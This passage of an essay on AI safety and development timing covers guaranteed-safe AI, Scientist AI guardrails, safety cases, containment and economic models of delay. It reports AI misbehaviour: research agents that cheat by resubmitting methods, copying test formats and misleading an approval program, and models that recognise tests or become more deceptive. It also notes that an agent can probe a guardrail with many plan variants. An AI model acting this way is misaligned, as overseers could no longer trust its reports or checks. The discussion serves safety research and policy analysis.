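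That belief may be reasonable. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, which makes a ban or oversight look much weaker than over a few decades. They also count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their estimates should be higher than forecasts of extinction by 2100. The layers may also not cover everything. RAND's work suggests that killing everyone would be difficult even for a powerful and hostile system, and supporters of the normal-technology view think that societies can keep capability from turning into power.

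The model can also understate the risk if the chance of success given to each of the four layers doesn't assume that the earlier layers have failed. If alignment had failed because the systems learned to hide their goals, oversight would also be less likely to work, because it depends on detecting those goals. Someone who gives alignment and oversight a 75 per cent chance each would put the risk of both failing at about 6 per cent. If concealment cut the chance that oversight worked to 25 per cent, the risk would be about 19 per cent.

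## Whether safety can be designed before the capability exists

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma for anyone trying to steer a new technology. While the technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

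Safety-first development faces the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it asks researchers to protect people from systems that nobody has built. Waiting to see what goes wrong faces the second half, because by then the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. Collingridge advised developing technologies in small steps and keeping them flexible, so that people could learn quickly from minor mistakes. This is close to Wildavsky's trial and error, and both fail when the first serious mistake leaves no chance to correct it.

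But the dilemma is about foreseeing effects, and a designer can sometimes make a thing safe without foreseeing how it will fail.

### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

In 1984 a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The factory had safeguards, including a cooling system for the storage tanks and equipment to neutralise escaping gas, but several of them were out of service. The gas came from a chemical that the factory made and then used to produce its pesticide. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that the factory didn't need to store tonnes of this chemical, and that without the stored chemical there would have been nothing to leak.

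Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to adding a guard. A guard has to work every time, and its designers have to anticipate how harm could occur. Removing the hazard also protects people from accidents nobody imagined.

Most AI safeguards block access to a dangerous capability without removing it. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or put a filter between the model and its users. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data comes closer to removing the hazard, because the model never learns it. More than 100 people from 13 countries set priorities for safety research around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and they judged this filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from a model that anyone can download.

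With AI, the dangerous ability is often what the company is selling. A pesticide factory can stop storing a dangerous intermediate and still sell pesticide, but an AI agent that cannot plan is no longer an agent. Two research programmes have looked for a way round this problem. One would keep the dangerous ability and prove that its use stays within limits, which in Kletz's terms is still a guard, though a much better one. The other would keep the AI's intelligence but remove its goals.

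### Guaranteed Safe AI

Suppose a company drives an autonomous car for a million miles without a failure and concludes that it fails less than once in a million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how much testing takes for granted. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to future failures. A million miles is also too short a test. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without failing, so the company would need about three million faultless miles to be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion.

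Tests are even less reliable when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of dangerous systems to supply a quantitative guarantee built from three components.

| Component | Its job | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
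| Safety specification | Describes mathematically which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Establishes how far the system meets the specification, given the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for a person to check |

A small example shows how they fit together. Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir that overflows when the water passes 100 centimetres. The world model is

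$$h_{t+1}=h_t+w_t-u_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the water level at hour $t$. The inflow $w_t$ can be anything from 0 to 4 centimetres an hour, and the outflow $u_t$ is 5 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. The specification is that $h_t$ never exceeds 100. The system opens the gate whenever the level is 95 or higher.

To prove that this is safe, suppose the level is now at most 99. If it is below 95, an hour's inflow adds at most 4, so it stays below 99. If it is between 95 and 99, the gate is open, and the level can reach at most $99+4-5=98$. Either way it is still at most 99 an hour later, and the same reasoning applies to every later hour, so a reservoir that starts at 99 or lower will never overflow. The proof covers every pattern of rainfall that the model allows, which testing could not do. If the controller is a neural network, the verifier also has to establish that the network opens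 the gate at every reading from 95 upwards, but nobody has to understand anything else about how the network works.

The guarantee is relative to the world model. If a storm brings 7 centimetres in an hour when the level is 99, the water reaches 101 and the reservoir overflows, although the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong in any one step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

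$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 each hour, the guarantee has a 99.8 per cent chance of holding for a day but only a 42 per cent chance of holding for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps if people use the interval to improve the model, but repeating the same check every day still leaves only a 42 per cent chance of a year without error. The proposal also includes monitoring for signs that the model is failing and keeping a simpler backup controller ready to take over.

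### Incomplete models and specifications nobody can write

A reservoir is easy to model, but an AI system that gives advice, writes software and negotiates with people affects almost everything. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that nobody could model the world accurately enough for such a system. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing for a range of human behaviour without predicting what any one person will do. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. Third, an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model is too.

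The third reply is less helpful than it sounds, because it implies only that a good world model could exist by the time a dangerous AI does. For safety to come first, people would have to build the model beforehand, without the dangerous system's help.

The specification may be the harder part. A controller that left the gate open permanently would satisfy the reservoir's specification and leave the town without water. An engineer can fix that by adding a minimum level, but nobody knows how to write down everything that a general assistant should avoid. "Never give harmful advice" requires a definition of harm, and people disagree about which cases count. Developers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once people or machines aim at it. The more capable the AI, the better it will be at finding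 cases where the measure and the real aim differ.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. But a developer who trains a model on examples of good behaviour doesn't claim to have a proof. A mistake in the specification can do more damage when developers claim a stronger guarantee, because people will trust the result more.

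The method looks most promising for narrow tasks with an obvious specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside an agreed area. The synthesiser might not protect against a new pathogen that isn't on its list. Still, devices like these could close some routes to catastrophe, and engineers can work on them now without knowing what the most capable AI will be like.

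### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the distinction between intelligence and agency. Intelligence includes understanding the world, while agency is the ability to change it to achieve goals. AI companies are combining the two because humans have both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but not agency.

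Like Guaranteed Safe AI, the system would have a world model, but here the model generates theories that might explain the available data. A separate inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. It doesn't pick the most likely theory and trust it. If $D$ is the data, $x$ is the situation and $y$ is a possible answer, the probability of $y$ is an average over all the theories $T$, weighted by how well the evidence supports each of them:

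$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T).$$

The Scientist AI would check an agent's proposed actions by averaging the risk across rival theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. One theory of the plant, which is 70 per cent probable, gives a 1 per cent chance that this will cause a leak. A rival theory, which is 30 per cent probable, gives a 20 per cent chance. The weighted average is $0.7\times1+0.3\times20=6.7$ per cent. If the operators tolerate a risk of 2 per cent, the Scientist AI blocks the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would have put the risk at 1 per cent and allowed it.

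Bengio and colleagues want to give their proposed system, the Scientist AI, no reason to influence anyone. Developers usually train an agent by rewarding it for what it achieves, and there may be many ways to earn the reward, including cheating. Bengio and colleagues would instead train the Scientist AI to estimate probabilities. Each probability has only one correct value for given data and assumptions, and they expect more computing power to bring the estimates closer to that value. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

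A system without goals could still affect the world through its forecasts. If voters believe a prediction that a candidate will lose, some may stay at home and make it true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect on events. A second copy of the system could screen the answers and withhold any that would have an unacceptable influence.

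### Turning a predictor into an agent

This design does not prevent someone from building an agent out of the predictor. A short program could use the Scientist AI to predict which of a thousand actions would be most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, feed the result back in and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the predictor still had none. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on stopping agency from emerging inside the system by accident. Their measures do little to stop a person from adding it from outside, so the design addresses misalignment better than misuse.

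*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that some developers will build agents anyway, so it also proposes the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent might then search for an action that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000, its errors are independent, and an agent can try 1,000 versions of a dangerous plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Operators would therefore have to treat repeated refusals as an alarm and stop the agent.

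To judge the plans of a superintelligent agent, the guardrail would need to predict the world about as well as the agent does. If a predictor that good were built first, it could protect people from later agents, and Bengio and colleagues hope it would also help researchers build superintelligence safely. But until its builders had protected it from theft and misuse, the predictor would bring a dangerous agent closer.

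### What the two programmes have achieved

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote a position paper, and Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan, before either group had a working system of the kind it wants. The results Dalrymple and colleagues could cite in 2024 came from much smaller problems. Engineers had verified controllers for aircraft and robots, and researchers had used language models to translate some simple kinds of program between programming languages, with a proof that both versions did the same thing. Doing this for ordinary programs was still an open problem.

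In May 2026 the researchers in Singapore listed guardrails without agency as needing more research. This suggests that experts from competing countries and companies think the idea is worth pursuing, and it does not show that the idea will fail. But frontier companies still relied mainly on training, monitoring and containment, and neither programme has yet shown that it can make a frontier model safe.

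The designs may also perform less well. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international laboratory that would have a monopoly on advanced AI and build safety in from the start. It would first try to match existing models with a provably safe system, and would stop if it could not. They admitted that the safer architectures they knew of could not compete with ordinary models that had more computing power. The laboratory could accept this loss of performance, called a "safety tax", only because nobody else would be allowed to build a rival system that avoided it.

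Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the work comes at the beginning. Once researchers have a good specification and automatic tools for checking systems against it, they can verify the next system with far less effort, whereas a developer who relies on testing needs new tests each time. This seems right for a controller whose job stays the same. But if each generation of AI can do new things, its specification and world model will keep growing too.

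### Learning from real systems

Many engineers think people learn to make a technology safe mainly by using it. Amodei thinks earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and Bostrom's argument for moving quickly depends on a period of rapid safety progress once researchers have a superintelligence to study.

OpenAI found direct evidence for this view in the summer of 2026, when staff using a model trained for long tasks saw kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. It concluded that deploying systems in stages is valuable. The example supports limited internal use more than public release, since the staff found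 the problems before any customer had the model.

The post appeared on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also learned a good deal about its models from that attack, but another company suffered part of the harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridge building to show that theory can make a technology far safer than trial and error does. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But the other side can use this history too, because the engineers who worked out the theory had many collapsed bridges to learn from.

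Real systems are also becoming harder to learn from. The researchers in Singapore thought Häggström's worry about models that recognise tests had become a practical problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that one of Anthropic's 2026 models stated so often that it was probably being tested that its good behaviour was not reliable evidence of alignment. If capable models increasingly recognise tests, the argument for waiting until there are better systems to study is weaker.

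The same group concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the safety measures existed before the capability, but nobody had used them.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems could help by doing safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether such systems can train a known fault out of a model, which is one part of that research.

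They chose ten faults that researchers already had tests for. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer a harmful request). For each fault, five agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then had about half an hour on one chip to train a small model. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

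If a model scored $b$ on a test before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method had closed a fraction

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent closes half of it. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that did brilliantly on two tests and nothing for a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

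For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing mostly still worked in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which would include some lucky ones. The more useful finding may be that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

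In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the finished Opus 4.8. If a weaker model can reliably help align a slightly stronger one, developers might be able to repeat the process with each generation and keep safety work ahead of capability. The experiment is far from establishing this, because it tested only one small step in capability and measured only ten known faults.

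A monitor that later read all 1,601 of the agents' attempts found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test into the training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their methods. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

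This study is the best evidence so far that spending more money can speed up safety research. It applies to faults that people have already identified and can measure, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are most afraid of a fault that the system conceals. The speed of research also depends on how soon a fault appears. One chip can test 1,440 ideas in a month if each test takes half an hour, but only six if the fault appears only after an agent has worked for five days. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which usually gives quicker feedback.

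### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI hopes that such documents will eventually become full safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but OpenAI wants the argument made earlier because a model can do harm during training.

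OpenAI had been moving in this direction since August, when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required each model to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release.

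OpenAI admits that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends mostly on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them from the computers they run on, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Other programs monitor the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. When a concern arises, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious kinds of violation, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

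In Kletz's terms these are all guards. Unlike the more ambitious designs, they already exist. A developer can also build a container before training the model that will go inside, so this kind of safety can come first. But it is hard to know how strong the container has to be. OpenAI tests it with today's strongest models, but it will have to hold the next one, whose hacking ability nobody has measured. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

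A safety case of this kind is most convincing when each new model is only a little more capable than the last, because it can then be based on the behaviour of a system that has already been studied, with a margin for error. After a large jump in capability, there is little evidence to base it on. Safety cases written before training therefore fit better with pacing than with a long pause followed by a leap to superintelligence.

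### Safety research that raises capability

Safety research can also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and others developed partly as safety research. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. The method made models more polite, less likely to offend and much more useful.

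It is hard to say whether the world would be safer without this method. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions and would probably have found another way to do it. The method gave them some real control over what models do, but it also helped pay for more capable ones.

Progress in capability can also be mistaken for progress in safety. In 2024 a group led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general capability. More capable models did better on many of the tests. Scores on a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, for example, depend largely on how much the model knows. The group used the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as advances in safety. A developer could spend its whole safety budget on problems that a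 larger model would have solved anyway.

The automated researchers avoid most of this problem, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after a short period of training. But the agents try to raise whatever score they are given, so somebody could give them tests of capability instead. Hausenloy and colleagues had a similar worry about safer architectures. If researchers worked out how to get the same ability from a smaller model that is easier to control, others could apply the technique to the largest models and make them far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would vet such research before sharing it. But if a safety method is kept secret, other developers cannot adopt it and outsiders cannot check that it works.

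Research that advances both safety and capability can still be worth doing if it advances safety more. In the earlier example, control arrived eight years after dangerous capability, and the world was exposed in between. A discovery that brought control forward by three years and capability by one would cut the exposure to six years. If it brought capability forward by four years instead, the exposure would grow to nine. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect this kind of harm from giving chalk to a climber. Nobody has measured the two effects for human feedback. A researcher choosing a project can ask whether a company with no interest in safety would pay for the result. If so, the work will probably get done without her, and she may do more good by studying concealed goals or building better containment.

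## How much delay a given fall in risk is worth

A delay is worthwhile if the fall in risk outweighs what people lose by waiting. Economists try to measure both in the same units, usually money or years of life, as governments do when deciding whether a safer road junction justifies its cost. With AI, they have to guess most of the inputs, so knowing which guesses change the totals is more useful than the totals themselves.

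### What removing a 1 per cent risk is worth

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that period at $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that this could justify spending about 5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) every year. The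 calculation leaves out future generations, but it assumes the money removes the whole risk. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP as they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. The comparison shows that a rich society will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, but it is weak evidence that a society should. Jones says there is little sense that 4 per cent was the best amount. The pandemic was also short, and people knew that staying at home reduced infections, whereas nobody knows nearly as well what would make AI safer.

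### How well the spending has to work

In Jones's model, people spend a share $s$ of GDP each year for $T$ years and then face a single risk of extinction, which is

$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right].$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and $\varphi$ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove. Spending equal to one year's GDP removes a fraction $\xi$ of the remaining removable risk. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk and ten years of spending, and sets both $\varphi$ and $\xi$ to one half. He finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

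Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random ones, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high by the paper's standard. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, while a fall in risk of a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This seems to be because the model compares ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same spending. People should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP if the risk is 10 per cent, 8.3 per cent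 if it is 5 per cent, and nothing if it is below about 2.4 per cent.

The simpler calculation still holds because it compares the $100,000 with all twenty years of payments. The case for heavy spending also still holds for someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent and expects the danger within about a decade. It doesn't hold for someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, unless she also gives future generations a lot of weight.

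Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other problems in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He lists ways the surveys behind the probabilities could be biased, including by how the organisers framed their questions. He also points out that the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete than with AI. That could mean Jones's figures are too high, or that the country spends too little on both dangers.

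Another of Lashkari's points favours more caution. People may dislike both a risk and not knowing its probability, so they might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. His most useful criticism is that Jones treats the speed of AI development and spending on safety as separate decisions, although most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. Delay is therefore one of the drawbacks of making AI safer.

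### Putting a price on a year

If AI would immediately and permanently raise everyone's income by half, a year's delay would cost the average American about $42,500. At the $10 million figure, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by more than 0.43 percentage points. If AI would also prevent nearly all other deaths, about 0.8 per cent of people would die because of the year's delay, so the risk from AI would have to fall by at least that much more.

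| What AI would bring | What a year's delay costs each person | Fall in risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more income | $8,500 | 0.09 points |
| 50 per cent more income | $42,500 | 0.43 points |
| 50 per cent more income and an end to nearly all deaths | $42,500 and a 0.8 per cent chance of dying | 1.2 points |

These benefits are invented, but the comparison explains much of the dispute. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept a year's delay for a smaller gain in safety than someone who expects it to cure ageing. This is why Bostrom's timing models often favour short waits.

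### Growth against extinction

The table values every extra dollar equally, although most people would gain less from a second $50,000 than they did from the first. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal, Jones examined how much difference this makes. AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year in his model, but each year of using it carries a small risk $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

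$$\delta\, v(c) < g,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is worth about $250,000 in the United States and average consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is now about 6. With a 1 per cent risk, the left side is 6 per cent and the right side 10, so society should use the AI. With a 2 per cent risk the left side is 12 per cent, and society should not start.

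As people get richer, they value life more and extra consumption less. Society should therefore stop when $v$ reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Value of $\gamma$ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
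|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The annual risk is 1 per cent in every row, but changing one number that nobody can observe directly shifts the result from a one-in-three risk to human existence to a few years of caution.

When $\gamma$ is above 1, wealth can raise welfare only up to a limit. At a $\gamma$ of 2, the welfare of an average American is 6 on Jones's scale, where death is 0, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so she shouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for infinite wealth. But doubling her lifespan at today's income would double her total welfare, ignoring discounting, so she could accept a risk of up to one in two. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens life because extra years are in the same units as the years people stand to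 lose, and they don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Studies of how people value safety give some evidence that $\gamma$ is low, which does not favour caution. According to the research Lashkari cites, someone with 10 per cent more income values her life at about 5 to 10 per cent more. In Jones's formula that implies a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, whereas a $\gamma$ of 2 implies she would value it at over 20 per cent more. But the studies compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so they are a poor guide to how people would feel about being 55 times richer.

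Even people who agree about $\gamma$ can differ over how much risk to accept. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her consumption. She would accept the 2 per cent annual risk that the average American refuses, while someone who consumes twice the average would refuse even 1 per cent. Rich and poor people would therefore tend to disagree about how fast the world should develop AI.

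In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a wider set of scenarios, including ones in which a misaligned AI waits before killing everyone. They find that a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if some risk remained. Only the assumption that welfare has no ceiling reverses that refusal, and even then the planner would give up a lot for safety.

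The choice between using AI and stopping also leaves out a temporary pause. An online extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, added one, but in August 2025 its author reported a coding error in the results on pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases.

### When growing faster is safer

Jones assumes that a society that stops using AI is safe from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. A society that stopped developing now would still have nuclear weapons and face whatever annual risk they bring. Their paper develops Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that growth can get humanity through a dangerous period.

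Total risk is approximately a sum over stages of technology. If $h_i$ is the annual danger of living at stage $i$, $t_i$ is the number of years spent there and $k_i$ is the danger of taking the step to the next stage, then

$$\text{total risk}\approx\sum_i (h_i t_i+k_i).$$

Faster growth shortens every $t_i$. If taking a step quickly makes it no more dangerous, $k_i$ stays the same, so faster growth always lowers the total. An earlier version of the paper also retains Aschenbrenner's point that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety.

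Hurrying may make the steps more dangerous. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can limit the safest rate of growth, though they say the rate stays above zero as long as there is any danger in standing still. Suppose a 20-year period carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, or 4 percentage points in all, and the steps taken in it add 1 point. Doubling the speed halves the period's risk to 2 points. If it also doubles the risk from the steps to 2 points, the total falls from 5 points to 4. At four times the speed, the period adds only 1 point but the steps add 4, so the total is back to 5.

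Their result is about speeding up all technologies together. A policy that sped up AI alone could bring forward the dangerous steps without bringing forward vaccines, stronger institutions or the wealth to pay for them. The result therefore gives little support to racing towards superintelligence. It is compatible with differential technological development, but it does count against stopping technology in general.

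The link between wealth and safety is also doubtful. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version assumed risk rises with consumption, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from technology itself. If so, becoming richer and more willing to pay for safety might not be enough to bring the risk down.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

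All these models treat the danger as known. If people are still finding out how dangerous AI is, delay can also help them avoid committing to a mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that spreads through many industries while society learns about its risks. They find that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

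Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 300. Adopting it now is worth $80-60=20$ on average. If people could learn which it is by waiting a year, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth $0.8\times 90=72$. But if they could withdraw the technology after losing only 20, adopting it now would be worth $80-4=76$, which is more than waiting.

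Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption when the damage it might do is large and proportional to its productivity. One interpretation is that most of the benefits and damage then lie in the future, so people give up relatively little by learning about the risks before adopting the technology. In their model, companies would adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists suggest a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries.

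Waiting helps only if people learn while they wait. The economist Joshua Gans studies the opposite case, in which people discover AI's harms by using it. Faster adoption is then generally better, because people find the harms sooner and can react to them, especially if they can withdraw the AI. Gans (2024) also warns that uncertainty about regulation has discouraged innovation in other fields. For example, patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after manufacturers faced the possibility of wider legal liability.

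This disagreement closely resembles the one between Wildavsky and those who want to anticipate dangers. Using a chatbot is a good way to learn about faults such as bad legal advice, because the company can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or an AI system that has taken control.

### A speed limit that moves

AI researchers learn about AI both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, so *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology in both ways. The company cannot scale the technology back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it is too willing to take risks because it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

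Their regulator sets a cap $\bar{\ell}_t$ on how far the technology may have advanced by date $t$. The company can choose any level $\ell_t$ as long as

$$\ell_t\le\bar{\ell}_t,$$

and pays no tax below the cap. The regulator puts the cap where she would stop if she controlled the technology herself, and moves it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however keen it is to take risks.

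The cap works because it allows the company to go slower. A company that is keener than society to advance will hold back only if it has learned something worrying, in which case society would want it to hold back too. A tax below the cap might make the company stop too early even when the technology looked good, and the regulator would then be tempted to abolish the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among rules with the same guarantee, the moving cap is the only one the regulator would always want to keep.

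Of Amodei's five principles, the capability thresholds come closest to this, provided the agency revises them as it learns. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days after each training run is less close, because it doesn't change with the evidence. The model can also include time to reduce the harm, for instance through safety research, which gives the regulator another reason to set a lower cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, since more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They also leave open whether AI needs any such policy yet. Their model is better suited to harms that build up visibly than to a catastrophe without warning, because a regulator can lower the cap only in response to something she has seen.

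### Promising safety and speed together

Governments may want to promise both that the danger will never exceed a limit and that AI will not arrive too late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when they can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

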